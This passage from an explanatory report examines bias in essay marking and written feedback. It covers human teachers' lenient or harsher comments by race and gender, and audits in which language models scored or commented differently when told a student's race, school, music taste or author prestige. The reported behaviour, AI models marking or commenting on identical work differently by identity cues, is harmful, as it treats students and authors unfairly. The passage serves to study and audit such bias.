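A model that marks essays is in much the same position as an exam marker, since it usually has only the essay and any details about the student in the prompt. If Quinn's explanation also holds for models, the score gap between two names should be larger, whichever name scores higher, when the model is told to give a single overall (holistic) score than when it is told to score against stated criteria. This prediction has not yet been tested.

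An audit could test it more cleanly than an experiment on teachers. The researcher can request the two scores in separate sessions and use the same number of points on both scales. Four prompts would also separate the two properties that Quinn's rubric combined:

| Prompt | Gap if vagueness causes it | Gap if breadth causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, no criteria | Large | Large |
| Overall quality, detailed criteria | Small | Large |
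| One aspect of the essay, no criteria | Large | Small |
| One aspect of the essay, detailed criteria | Small | Small |

The analysis should compare the gaps directly rather than test whether each one is significant. If rubrics help teachers mainly by slowing them down, they are less likely to help a model, except perhaps when it is prompted to write out its reasoning before giving a score.

Rubrics also affect the accuracy of a model's scores. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compared several models with human markers, without varying the students' identities. Strong models agreed moderately well with the humans on holistic scores, at about 0.6 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they scored separate traits, they were often harsher than humans on grammar and conventions, and short keyword prompts generally worked better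 than long rubric-style ones. A detailed rubric could therefore narrow the gap between names while making the scores less accurate, so an audit needs to measure both the gap and the accuracy.

A rubric may do even less to reduce bias when the cue is the student's own writing style. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether ordinary differences in style are enough to bias a model's marks, and a later section describes style penalties that persist despite a rubric.

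## Teachers' praise and criticism of the same work

In most of the experiments described so far, work received the same mark or a slightly lower one when it carried a name associated with a disadvantaged group. Written comments can show the opposite pattern. White Americans tend to praise a poor essay more and criticise it less if they think the writer is Black, which psychologists call a positive feedback bias.

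### Kinder comments on a bad essay

Much of the evidence comes from Kent Harber, a psychologist at Rutgers University. In *Feedback to minorities* (Harber, 1998), White undergraduates commented on an essay that they believed a fellow student had written, and they expected that student to receive their comments. Some thought the writer was Black and others thought the writer was White. They were less critical when they thought the writer was Black, and a second experiment gave the same result. Macmillan Learning's textbook *Social Psychology* quotes an evaluator who thought the writer was White and responded to such bad college work by wanting to "lay my head down on the table and cry". No evaluator who thought the writer was Black wrote anything so harsh about the same essay.

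Croft (2011) explains in *The Feedback Withholding Bias* that Harber subtracted the number of unfavourable remarks about the essay's content from the number of favourable ones. He analysed remarks about mechanics, such as spelling and grammar, separately, and found the leniency only in the remarks on content.

Harber suggests that evaluators softened their comments for social reasons. A misspelt word is wrong whoever wrote it, so correcting it reveals little about what the evaluator thinks of the writer. Whether an argument is weak is more a matter of opinion, and an evaluator who is afraid of giving offence can leave the criticism out or put it more gently. If the leniency came from an automatic response to the writer's race, it should have affected the corrections too. This inference is reasonable, but remarks on mechanics may leave less room for leniency of any kind, because people rarely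 praise correct punctuation.

Live Science's *'Positive Bias' May Be Hurting Minority Students* describes a similar experiment that Harber and colleagues published in 2012, with 113 White middle-school and high-school teachers. The teachers came from two public school districts in the New York area, one middle-class and White, the other working-class and racially mixed. Each commented on a poorly written essay that the researchers attributed to a Black, Latino or White student. According to Rutgers' *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?*, the teachers believed the student would receive their comments and that the researchers wanted to see how much the advice helped. They gave more praise and less criticism when they thought the student was Black or Latino. The bias again affected remarks on content but not mechanics, as Garcia Coppersmith, Kleen and colleagues (2024) note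 in *Same Idea, Shifting Standards*.

Washington Monthly's *the soft bigotry of low expectations quantified* (2012) reports that teachers who felt little support from colleagues and administrators gave more lenient comments to the Black student, while well-supported teachers did not. The Latino student got more lenient comments from both groups. This is weak evidence that support matters only for the Black student, because dividing 113 teachers among three students leaves about 38 for each, or about 19 at each level of support. Differences between such small groups often arise by chance. The teachers also saw only one essay, a bad one, so the experiment can't show whether a good essay would attract extra praise.

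Counting compliments may not capture a comment's tone either. In *The conflicted language of interracial feedback*, Reeves, Pennebaker and colleagues (2019) collected long comments from White undergraduates on a poor essay supposedly written by a Black or White fellow student. The Black writer received more open praise and more encouragement to pursue a career involving writing. But the style of the comments did not match their favourable substance, so measuring only one would have missed part of the difference.

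### Extra praise or missing criticism?

Subtracting criticism from praise gives a simple measure of leniency, but the same result can come from very different comments. Suppose an evaluator gives a White student three compliments and five criticisms. The table shows two ways the evaluator could be more lenient towards a Black student who wrote the same essay.

| Comments | Compliments | Criticisms | Compliments minus criticisms |
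|---|---|---|---|
| White student | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Black student, with extra praise | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Black student, with criticism left out | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The measure rises from −2 to 0 in both cases, but the Black student still learns about all five faults if the teacher adds praise, and about only three if the teacher leaves out criticism.

Croft and Schmader (2012), in *The feedback withholding bias*, separated praise from criticism by having evaluators highlight good and bad writing. Croft's 2011 thesis describes two such experiments in detail. The participants were University of British Columbia students who thought they were helping with a mentoring programme for high-school students. They expected to give their feedback directly to the writers by email and video conference, and signed a consent form for the video call. Each essay came with a profile that included the writer's ethnic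 background.

The participants highlighted passages that needed improvement in blue and well-written passages in yellow, then gave each essay a score out of 100. The researchers measured criticism and praise by the length of the highlighting in centimetres. Every participant evaluated one essay attributed to a White student and another attributed to a minority student. The researchers swapped the student profiles between the essays from one participant to the next, so that differences between the essays would not be mistaken for an effect of ethnicity.

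In the experiment with a Black author, 62 White and Asian participants highlighted an average of 46.5 centimetres of the White author's essay as needing improvement, but only 35.0 centimetres of the Black author's, a quarter less. The difference was statistically significant, but its true size is very uncertain, with a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 21 centimetres. Neither the amount of praise nor the score out of 100 differed significantly, so comparing scores alone would have missed the bias.

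The other experiment, with 52 White participants and an Aboriginal Canadian author, found no overall difference in criticism, praise or scores. Croft suggests that people may be less careful about showing prejudice against Aboriginal Canadians, whom the media seldom discuss. Participants in this experiment, which came first, highlighted more good writing than bad, so Croft changed the instructions for the later group, telling them to highlight only passages that were very good or greatly in need of improvement. The change in author, the change in instructions or chance could explain the different results. The evidence for withholding as a general tendency therefore comes from one modest experiment, though Harber's teachers also gave less criticism to minority students.

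Centimetres of highlighting are also a crude measure of criticism. An evaluator who highlights five clumsy phrases makes more criticisms than one who highlights a whole paragraph because it lacks evidence, but highlights less text. Written comments would show what the student had missed, though they are harder to count.

### Why evaluators hold back

An evaluator who expects little of Black students may sincerely think a mediocre essay is good. Psychologists call this shifting standards, because "good" comes to mean "good for a student from that group". Or the evaluator may notice every fault but not mention some of them, to avoid seeming prejudiced or discouraging the student.

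Croft's experiments support the explanation that people withhold criticism from minority authors for fear of seeming prejudiced. A questionnaire measured how much participants wanted to avoid prejudice because of their own values (internal motivation) and because other people would disapprove (external motivation). Participants with stronger external motivation withheld more criticism from the minority author, but only among those with weak internal motivation. This pattern appeared in both experiments, including the one that found no overall gap.

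In the experiment with an Aboriginal author, the participants who cared mainly about other people's disapproval also gave the minority essay a higher score. Croft suggests they did this to be consistent, because they had already left out some of their criticism. Sympathy for minority students and a wish to protect them did not predict withholding criticism in that experiment.

These findings depend on differences between people that the researchers did not assign at random, and people who worry about disapproval may differ from others in many other ways. The participants also answered the questionnaire after evaluating the essays, so having just gone easy on a minority student could have affected their answers. An earlier experiment by Harber and colleagues (2010) avoids some of these problems. White trainee teachers took a loaded survey on social issues that threatened their image of themselves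 as egalitarian, and their positive bias tended to increase. The finding that well-supported teachers were less biased also fits, if support makes an accusation of racism less frightening.

There is also evidence for shifting standards. Garcia Coppersmith and colleagues had teachers respond aloud to a child's solution to a maths problem in a simulated classroom. They randomly assigned each teacher a class of mostly Black, Latino or White children. Compared with teachers given a mostly White class, those given a mostly Black class both expected the problem to be harder for a typical pupil and gave more substantial praise for the same solution. Teachers given a mostly Latino class also expected more difficulty, but the researchers did not find that they gave more praise, so low expectations may be only part of the explanation.

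The contrast between content and mechanics can't distinguish between the two explanations, because shifting standards would also affect opinions about an argument more than corrections to spelling. A better test would have evaluators comment on the same essays both privately and in messages to the student. If their standards have shifted, they should think more highly of the Black student's essay even in private. If they are afraid of seeming prejudiced to the student, the gap should shrink or disappear in the private comments.

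People soften comments that the writer will read, whoever the writer is. Nishen and Kessels (2022) call this feedback inflation, and *Performance-Feedback* (Benoît, Perry and Reuben, 2026) reports something similar from an online experiment in Britain. Participants wrote short essays about a picture, and others graded them from 1 to 5 and commented on them. Comments that the writer would see on an essay graded 2 were on average as positive as confidential comments on an essay graded 3. Positive feedback bias may be a stronger form of this softening.

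This could also explain why grades and comments can show opposite biases. Quinn's teachers rated a story without writing anything to the boy. Croft points out that evaluators' judgments were also private in other experiments where they judged disadvantaged students more harshly. In one, from 1983, people watched a girl answer test questions with mixed success. They rated her performance lower if they had first seen her in a run-down playground rather than a well-kept park. A teacher with the same low expectations might give her a lower mark and then write her a kinder comment.

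Language models learn to write from people who have reputations to protect, though the models have none themselves. A later section describes similar patterns in model comments.

### Why extra praise can do harm

The student in Harber's and Croft's experiments was fictional, so the researchers could not measure whether lenient comments harmed anyone. Other research gives several reasons to expect harm.

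Most obviously, lenient feedback deprives students of advice. Some writers in the British experiment could revise their essays after reading the comments, and Benoît and colleagues found that more concrete feedback led to larger improvements. Leniency may also mislead students about larger decisions. Croft cites research in which White student advisers were less likely to warn Black students than White students that a planned course load would be too hard.

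Students can allow for kindness if everyone receives the same amount. Benoît and colleagues found that writers seemed to expect some flattery and took it into account. This is harder when the amount depends on race. Suppose a teacher writes "good effort" on White students' essays that deserve a 3 and on Black students' essays that deserve a 2. A Black student who thinks the phrase means what it does on a White classmate's essay will overestimate their own essay by a point. If the student suspects the difference and discounts all praise, deserved praise will lose its value too.

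Praise can also reveal low expectations. *Low expectations don't always sound like low expectations* (Pedro, 2026) describes a recent review by Brummelman and colleagues, which argues that praise, help and consolation can all do this. The review proposes a theory and contains no new experiment. *Breaking the cycle of mistrust* (Yeager et al., 2014) lists patronising praise, harsher discipline and colder treatment among the reasons African American adolescents may come to mistrust teachers.

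Students who expect prejudice may see unsoftened criticism as a sign of bias, so it isn't a simple solution. Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) tested this by giving Black and White undergraduates detailed, largely negative feedback from a White reviewer on the students' own essays. Some students received only the criticism, and others also received general praise for their enthusiasm and style. A third group read that the reviewer had high standards and believed the student could meet them. The table compares how Black and White students viewed the reviewer.

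| Feedback | Black students compared with White students |
|---|---|
| Criticism alone | Significantly more likely to think the reviewer was biased |
| Criticism with general praise | Somewhat more likely to think so |
| Criticism with high standards and assurance | No more likely to think so |

Black students who received only criticism also reported the lowest motivation. When the criticism came with high standards and an assurance that they could meet them, Black students responded as positively as White students did. Psychologists call this combination wise feedback. *Wise feedback*, a guide for economics teachers, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the combination worked better than adding only praise or only high standards to the criticism.

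To a student who knows the stereotypes about their group, a critical comment might mean that the reviewer is demanding, or that the reviewer thinks people like the student can't write. Mentioning high standards gives the student another explanation for the criticism, and the assurance shows that the reviewer does not doubt the student's ability. General praise does neither, and the student may take it as consolation. However, every student in the experiment received plenty of criticism, so it does not show what happens when a student receives only praise.

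Yeager and colleagues tested the idea in schools with randomised experiments. In two of them, students received comments on an essay with one of two notes. The wise note mentioned the teacher's high standards and belief that the student could meet them. The control note, as higheredpraxis explains in *Tip*, said only that the comments were meant as feedback. The wise note made students more likely to submit a revised essay in one experiment and improved their final drafts in the other. In a further experiment at a low-income high school, students were taught to see criticism as a sign of their teachers' high standards and belief in them.

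The effects were generally larger for African American students than for White students, and largest for African American students who distrusted their school. Among these students, the wise note also halted a decline in trust that continued for two years in the control group. This is stronger evidence than ratings of a reviewer would be, because it comes from the students' own behaviour. It shows that a student can benefit from a sentence explaining the criticism even when the criticism stays the same.

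### What happens when teachers write it themselves

In those experiments, the researchers wrote the crucial sentences. Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* that earlier research looked only at how students received wise feedback, not at whether teachers could write it.

In an experiment published in Educational Researcher in 2026, Copur-Gencturk of the University of Southern California, Thacker and Cimpian tested the effect of asking teachers to communicate high expectations. *What happens when teachers are asked to communicate high expectations?* (Pedro, 2026) reports the main results. The 963 American teachers commented on maths work shown next to a photograph of the supposed student. The work stayed the same while the student's race and gender varied. The researchers told a random half of the teachers only to give specific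 feedback as they normally would. They told the rest to also stress their high standards and make clear that the student could meet them.

| Percentage of feedback that contained | Usual instruction | High-expectations instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Both a strength and a weakness | 26.4 | 38.6 |
| A positive remark about mathematical ability | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| A negative remark about mathematical ability | 0.5 | 2.7 |
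| A negative remark about effort | 0.5 | 2.8 |

The teachers with the extra instruction were also about half as likely to write a comment that named neither a strength nor a weakness, so in that sense their comments were more specific. But they were no better at analysing whether the solution was right, and they gave no more suggestions tailored to the student. They also wrote more about the student as a person. Some of those remarks, such as telling a child that they lack ability, contradicted the researchers' instruction to express a belief that the student could meet high standards.

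The extra criticism varied by students' race and gender. The instruction increased negative remarks about ability for White and Black girls, and White boys were the only group without a significant increase in negative remarks about effort. The university's announcement of the study (Evaristo, 2026) calls these differences small.

The differences between groups of students are also uncertain. If each teacher had written one comment, 2.7 per cent of the comments in one half of the experiment would be about 13 comments, divided among at least four groups of students. More comments per teacher would raise that number, but several comments by the same teacher are not independent evidence. As with Quinn's two grading scales, only a direct comparison of the increases could show that the groups differ. The evidence for a general rise in remarks about ability and effort is stronger than the evidence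 for differences between students.

However, bias is likely to appear in remarks about ability. Copur-Gencturk, Thacker and Cimpian (2023), in *Teachers’ race and gender biases and the moderating effects of their beliefs*, gave 458 American teachers maths solutions with randomly assigned names. When a solution was not fully correct, the teachers thought boys had more mathematical ability than girls, although they rated the work's correctness and the students' effort equally for both. They showed no racial bias on average. Teachers can therefore be biased about a student's ability even when they judge the work fairly, and an instruction that draws attention to the student's potential gives that bias more chance to appear in written feedback.

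*Written Feedback as a Window into Teachers' Mindset Beliefs*, presented at a conference in April 2026, coded 541 teachers' comments on maths work with randomly assigned student photographs. It classed comments as growth-oriented if they treated ability as something that can develop, fixed if they treated it as settled, or neutral. Most teachers wrote growth-oriented comments and very few wrote fixed ones. Black girls received the fewest growth-oriented comments and the most neutral ones, while both Black and White boys received more growth-oriented comments.

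The abstract gives no percentages, so the size of these differences is unclear. The differences are another reason to examine race and gender together, because an average over all Black students would combine the girls, who received the least encouraging comments, with boys who did comparatively well.

### Gender and the classroom

The evidence that evaluators also go easier on women is less clear. Benoît and colleagues cite several studies in which women received more positive feedback than men. In a 2021 experiment by Jampol and Zayas, for example, participants wrote kinder comments on a poor essay when they thought a woman had written it. But when Benoît and colleagues controlled for the essay in their own experiment, they found that women and men received equally positive comments.

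The two experiments differ in ways that might matter. Jampol and Zayas used one bad essay and invented its author. In the British experiment, real writers produced essays of varying quality and chose an alias that matched their own gender. The researchers therefore did not assign names at random, and the comparison depends on the adjustment for differences between essays. A bias that mainly softens criticism may also be easier to detect on poor work, where there is more criticism to soften. The evaluators were members of an online panel, so the result is weak evidence about teachers. Although the paper dates from August 2026, the researchers ran the experiment before ChatGPT became widely available, so the evaluators wrote the comments themselves.

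Research in classrooms does not clearly confirm Harber's results on race. Garcia Coppersmith and colleagues describe a 2007 meta-analysis by Tenenbaum and Ruck, which combined experiments with studies of ordinary teaching. It found that teachers directed more positive and neutral speech, such as encouragement and questions, at White students than at Black and Latino students, and about equal amounts of negative speech. Garcia Coppersmith and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Pollard that found no relation between a student's race and grades or feedback in maths.

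Many of the classroom studies did not hold the students' work constant, so some of the difference in encouragement may reflect what the students had done. Classroom teachers also know their students, and they have less time to consider how a quick remark sounds than an evaluator has when writing to a stranger. Harber's experiments are better evidence of how a student's race affects what an evaluator writes, but they used poorly written essays by students the evaluators did not know, which makes leniency especially likely. The experiments are a good reason to check feedback for extra praise and missing criticism, but they give much less reason to assume that every Black student receives such feedback.

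## Scores from chatbots told who the student is

In 2023 Melissa Warr, an education researcher at New Mexico State University, and two colleagues had ChatGPT score the same student writing many times, changing only the description of the student, a hypothetical 8th-grader. The descriptions varied the student's race, social class or type of school, and a control prompt left these details out. The model was GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

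### Labels for race, class and school

Mishra (2023), in *BAIS*, found that GPT-3.5 gave higher scores when the prompt stated the student's race than when it did not, but scores for "Black" and "White" students did not differ significantly. Class and school made more difference, with students from low-income families or public schools scoring lower than affluent students at elite private schools. New Mexico State University's *AI in education* notes that the prompts used phrases such as "inner-city public school".

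Warr and her colleagues treated the school labels as implicit cues to race. They concluded that OpenAI's safeguards had suppressed bias only when race was stated explicitly. But "inner-city public school" also suggests a poorer family and weaker teaching, and a model might give higher scores to any student described as attending an elite private school, whatever the student's race. Researchers could find out which affected the score by varying race and school separately, with some Black students at the elite school and some White students at the inner-city one. A penalty for the school would still be unfair, since the writing was the same.

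Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025), in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, describe how GPT-3.5's scores also depended on which descriptions had come earlier in the same conversation. Scoring each version in a fresh session avoids this.

### One word about music

Few teachers would type a student's race into a prompt, so the researchers next put the cue in the essay itself. For *GenAI is Racist. Period* (Mishra, Warr and Oster, 2024), Mishra wrote a short, misspelt passage about getting ready to do homework. In one version the student walks around to rap music, and in the other to classical music. The researchers told five models that a 7th-grader had written the passage and asked for "highly personalized feedback" and a score from 0 to 100. Each model scored each version 50 times.

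All five gave the classical version a higher average score, and the post concluded that the tools were racist. Readers objected that websites often describe classical music as good for the brain, so the models might link it with studying rather than with White students. A week later, Warr, Mishra and Oster (2024), in *Racist or just biased?*, repeated the test, replacing classical music with country, which Americans associate mainly with White listeners. The table gives the average scores from both tests.

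| Model | Classical | Rap | Gap | Country | Rap (second test) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.72 | 82.52 | 2.20 | 82.80 | 83.10 | −0.30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.96 | 77.22 | 1.74 | 78.29 | 77.74 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 84.70 | 83.50 | 1.20 | 83.90 | 85.06 | −1.16 |
| Claude Opus | 80.96 | 80.84 | 0.12 | 80.79 | 80.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemini | 81.43 | 81.02 | 0.41 | 79.76 | 81.42 | −1.66 |

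In the first test, only GPT-4 Turbo's gap was statistically significant. With five models tested at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23 per cent. All five gaps were in the same direction, which is some further evidence of bias, though this would happen one time in sixteen with unbiased models. The pattern disappeared in the second test, where three of the five models scored the rap version higher.

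If the models had been marking down students they inferred were Black, scores for rap should have been lower than those for country as well. The results fit a small bonus for classical music better than a penalty for rap. Warr and colleagues concede that the question is complicated but still argue that the high status of classical music has racial roots and that the models reproduce that status. That may be true of the culture, but the first post made a different claim.

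Both tests included the rap version, so they also give a rough idea of the noise in the scores. GPT-4o's average for that version rose by 1.56 points between the tests, more than the 1.20-point gap between classical and rap.

The comments are firmer evidence of an effect. Claude gave the classical and rap versions almost equal scores, but it wrote more complex comments for the student who liked classical music. By a standard formula based on word and sentence length, its feedback was at a reading level of grade 9.2 for the classical version and 8.3 for the rap version, a highly significant difference. In the second test, its feedback was at grade 8.5 for country and 8.3 for rap. Mishra and colleagues write that all five models showed this pattern, but Gemini's comments were slightly more complex for the rap version.

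These runs all used the same essay, so they can't show whether the word would matter in other essays. Quinn's experiment, which used one story, has the same limitation.

Warr's 2025 slides, *GenAI and Equity*, describe a similar test in maths. A student's work averaged 97.23 points when a problem mentioned organic quinoa from Whole Foods, an expensive grocery chain, and 95.82 when it mentioned rice from Dollar General, a discount chain. Both versions gave the price as $8.99 a packet, which is odd for rice at Dollar General, so the model may have reacted to an implausible problem rather than to a sign that the student was poorer.

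### What one pair of scores can prove

Hardy (2026) gives a more striking example in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, a paper mostly about how well language models agree with human markers. Hardy asked ChatGPT to score a third-grader's misspelt story out of 2, and changed only the word in the prompt that gave the student's race. The story got 1 when the word was "White" and 0 when it was "Black".

The comments also differed, with much the same content but a harsher tone for the second student. Both listed nearly the same misspellings, but the first student had made "several" errors and the second "numerous" ones. The first comment ended with credit for "some attempt to convey the story", while the second mentioned only "significant issues".

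The example shows that a teacher could receive these two responses to the same work. Hardy points out that a teacher may well generate only one response, and then nobody would notice the problem. But a single pair can't prove that the label caused the difference. If the model gives this story a 1 in half of its runs and a 0 in the other half, whatever the label, the two versions will get different scores half the time, and the "White" version will score higher one time in four. The harsher comment is not independent evidence either, because a run that produces a low score by chance will tend to produce harsher criticism too.

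Repeating the test would be a fairly easy way to check whether the model is biased. If it were unbiased, six pairs with unequal scores would all favour the same label only one time in 32. The test also needs a control in which the changed word has nothing to do with race, because even trivial changes to a prompt can affect the output. In Hardy's own paper, adding one or two blank spaces to the start or end of a prompt was enough to make a model write a very different document.

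### Stated identities and later models

New Mexico State University reports that Warr found more bias in GPT-4o than in earlier models. When the prompt named the student's race, the bias was "not in the expected direction", and the feedback for White students used less confident and more analytical language. The university gives no figures for the size of these differences.

*Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, presented at a conference in March 2026, reports a larger test of GPT-4o that used writing by 652 real students, all American adolescents. GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 scored each student's writing out of 100, with and without a description of the student, and with and without a rubric.

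Adding the description raised scores by about 2.2 points, and adding the rubric lowered them by about 3. With both, scores did not differ significantly from those for the writing alone. Without the rubric, the description raised scores by 1.73 points for White students, 1.75 for Hispanic students and 2.16 for mixed-race students. Scores did not change significantly for Black, Asian, male or nonbinary students.

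The results do not strongly support the researchers' suggestion that newer models inflate marginalised students' scores to seem fair, because White students gained as much as Hispanic students. The results also do not show that Black students gained less than other groups, because the researchers did not compare the groups' gains directly. The researchers also never swapped the descriptions between students, so any difference between groups could reflect the students' writing as well as the descriptions.

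The simplest interpretation is that the models gave higher scores when they had a description of the student. GPT-3.5 also gave higher scores when Warr and her colleagues stated a race. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* mentions a study, possibly the same one, in which students labelled Black or White outscored both Hispanic students and those with no stated race. An audit therefore needs to compare one label with another, because comparing "Black" with no label could make a general increase in scores look like favouritism.

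Other tests have found little or no bias. In *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models*, Baldwin had models choose which of two students should receive an award for their standardised test results, with race implied rather than stated. GPT-3.5 chose the Black student 66.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4 did so 51.3 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from half (p = 0.557). By a rough calculation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from 47 to 56 per cent, so any preference it had was much weaker than GPT-3.5's.

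The tutoring charity UPchieve expected AI tools that forecast students' performance to be seriously biased and was "pleasantly surprised", according to Digital Promise's *How Three Organizations Are Using GenAI to Advance Equity* (2024). But UPchieve's *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments* describes an apparent bias in favour of the charity's largest group of students, which depended on how the researchers worded the prompt.

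The most thorough null result comes from outside education. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* changed only the applicant's name in hiring, lending and medical triage cases, and none of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. When the researchers planted artificial disparities, the audit measured them at about the right size, so it would probably have detected a sizeable bias. Essays may differ from loan applications, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a name will change the score a newer model gives.

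### How a whole-number score can hide a difference

A cue can affect a language model's grading even when two scores are equal. Before the model produces a score, it assigns a probability to every score it might give. If the software always picks the most likely one, the user sees only that whole number, not the probabilities.

Suppose a model marks an essay from 1 to 6 and the name at the top changes its probabilities as follows.

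| Score | Probability under name A | Probability under name B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The most likely score is 4 under both names, so the student gets a 4 either way. The expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, is different:

Name A: 0.20 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 4.0

Name B: 0.40 × 3 + 0.50 × 4 + 0.10 × 5 = 3.7

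The name lowers the student's expected score by 0.3 points but does not change the stated score. If the software instead draws scores at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, the gap will appear in the average of many runs. An auditor would need about 70 runs under each name to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap for this essay.

Whole numbers can also exaggerate a difference. For example, a model might give a borderline essay a 3 with probability 0.45 under name A and 0.55 under name B, and a 4 otherwise. The expected scores are 3.55 and 3.45, only 0.1 apart, but the most likely score drops from 4 to 3. A hidden shift therefore harms students whose work is close to a boundary. An audit of stated scores can also find the shift if it includes enough essays, because some will be borderline.

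### Score probabilities in AI peer review

Researchers have compared stated and expected scores mainly in peer review, where experts judge whether a scientific paper deserves publication. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and rate them from 1 to 10. They changed only the author's name or university on each paper. For seven of the models, they also calculated an expected rating from the probabilities the model gave to the possible ratings after writing its comments.

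The first three columns of figures below come from the papers the conference had accepted. The last column excludes ties and gives the first group's share of the remaining comparisons.

| Comparison | Rating | First group higher (%) | Second group higher (%) | Tie (%) | First group's share without ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, stronger against weaker university | Stated | 4.3 | 1.5 | 94.2 | 74 |
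| | Expected | 68.6 | 26.6 | 4.8 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, stronger against weaker university | Stated | 1.7 | 1.1 | 97.2 | 61 |
| | Expected | 56.8 | 27.7 | 15.5 | 67 |
| Ministral 8B, male against female name at MIT | Stated | 1.2 | 3.7 | 95.0 | 24 |
| | Expected | 40.2 | 47.8 | 12.0 | 46 |

The university hardly affected Ministral 8B's stated ratings, since 94 per cent of comparisons were ties. In the expected ratings, almost all the ties disappeared, and the stronger university was rated higher more than two thirds of the time. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this a hidden bias that is much stronger than the visible one.

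The stated ratings hide bias, but the bias in the expected ratings is not clearly stronger. The percentages count how often one university beat the other and ignore the margin. Because the researchers rounded expected ratings to two decimal places, a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of a whole point. Almost any change to a prompt will shift the probabilities slightly, so it is unsurprising that the ties disappeared. The lopsided wins are better evidence of bias, and they were about as lopsided in the stated ratings (74 per cent) as in the expected ones (72 per cent). For gender, the expected ratings make Ministral 8B appear less biased. Women's names won about three quarters of the untied comparisons in the stated ratings but only 54 per cent in the expected ones.

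Macharla Vasu and colleagues also suggest that safety training may have masked a preference in the models without removing it. Rounding is a simpler explanation for the ties, because a model without that training would also produce many of them on a ten-point scale. Comparing the same model before and after safety training would help distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the bias affected decisions. QwQ 32B scored 21.4 per cent of rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when the author's university was stronger, and 17.5 per cent when it was weaker. It scored 3.2 per cent of accepted papers below the threshold when the university was stronger, and 7.9 per cent when it was weaker.

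Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, found a similar preference in stated scores alone. They had GPT-4o-mini assess ten published papers under 40 names and four American universities, repeating each combination 50 times. Papers from the less prestigious universities got lower quality scores in every field. The effects on recommendations to reject were smaller, and most were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though a penalty for women at the less prestigious universities was. Naming an author reduced recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the usual rate, which is another case of a model becoming more generous when told who wrote the work.

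In both audits, the author's university had a more consistent effect than gender. Similarly, the type of school had more effect on GPT-3.5 than a stated race. Howell and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to avoid racial and gender bias but not bias based on institutional status. Neither audit tests that explanation, but it is a reason for an audit of essay marking to vary the student's school as well as the name.

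## The Stanford audit of written comments on 600 essays

Most of the audits described so far compared scores, and those that compared comments mainly used a single short piece of writing. In *Marked Pedagogies*, the Stanford researchers Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had language models comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, changing only a one-sentence description of the student.

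The essays came from PERSUADE, a large public collection of student writing. Half were letters to a principal about whether community service should be compulsory, and half used an article to argue that a face-like landform on Mars is natural. Four models commented on them, two from Meta (Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 3.3 70B) and two from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o). These models were already older when the paper appeared, and Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race*, notes that the researchers did not test newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.8. Tan and colleagues expect the problem to persist because earlier research found biased associations in several generations of models, but only repeating the audit could confirm that.

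The baseline prompt had the model act as a middle-school English teacher and write comments, each on a particular passage, that would "best address the student's needs". It included no information about the student. Twelve other prompts each added one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class." With 13 prompts, 600 essays and four models, the audit produced 31,200 sets of comments.

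The paper's title refers to markedness, an idea from linguistics. People tend to mention a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed default, so American texts often state that someone is Black but seldom that someone is White. Tan and colleagues therefore compared comments for Black, Hispanic and Asian students with those for White students, and comments for female students with those for male students. They also compared low achievers with high achievers and unmotivated students with motivated ones. For English learners and students with a learning disability, they used comments from the baseline prompt as the comparison.

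The Stanford researchers adapted their method from *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023). That study had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write self-descriptions of imaginary people, then looked for words that distinguished each group from the default one. The descriptions contained none of the insulting words on an existing list of stereotypes about Black people. But one described a Black woman's eyes as sparkling with "strength and resilience", and such words were typical of her group. A ready-made list of insults would have missed this, which is a good reason to find the distinctive words by analyzing the text itself.

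### Finding the words that differ

Simple comparisons of word counts give poor results, as Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) showed in *Fightin' Words* using United States Senate speeches on abortion. When they ranked words by the difference in how often each party used them, the lists filled up with words like "to" and "the", which are so common that small random variations produce large differences. When they used the ratio instead, the lists filled up with rare words like "bankruptcy", which one party had happened to use a few times.

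Their solution, which Tan and colleagues used, takes the ratio but also allows for how uncertain it is. Let y_A be the number of times a word appears in the comments under label A, and n_A the total number of words in those comments, with y_B and n_B the same for label B. The log-odds ratio is

δ = ln[(y_A + α) / (n_A + α₀ − y_A − α)] − ln[(y_B + α) / (n_B + α₀ − y_B − α)]

and its z-score is

z = δ / √(1/(y_A + α) + 1/(y_B + α))

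The extra terms come from a Dirichlet prior, which works as if the researcher had already seen α₀ words under each label, including α occurrences of the word in question. This pulls the ratio towards zero, especially for rare words. Tan and colleagues based the prior on the combined word counts from both sets of comments.

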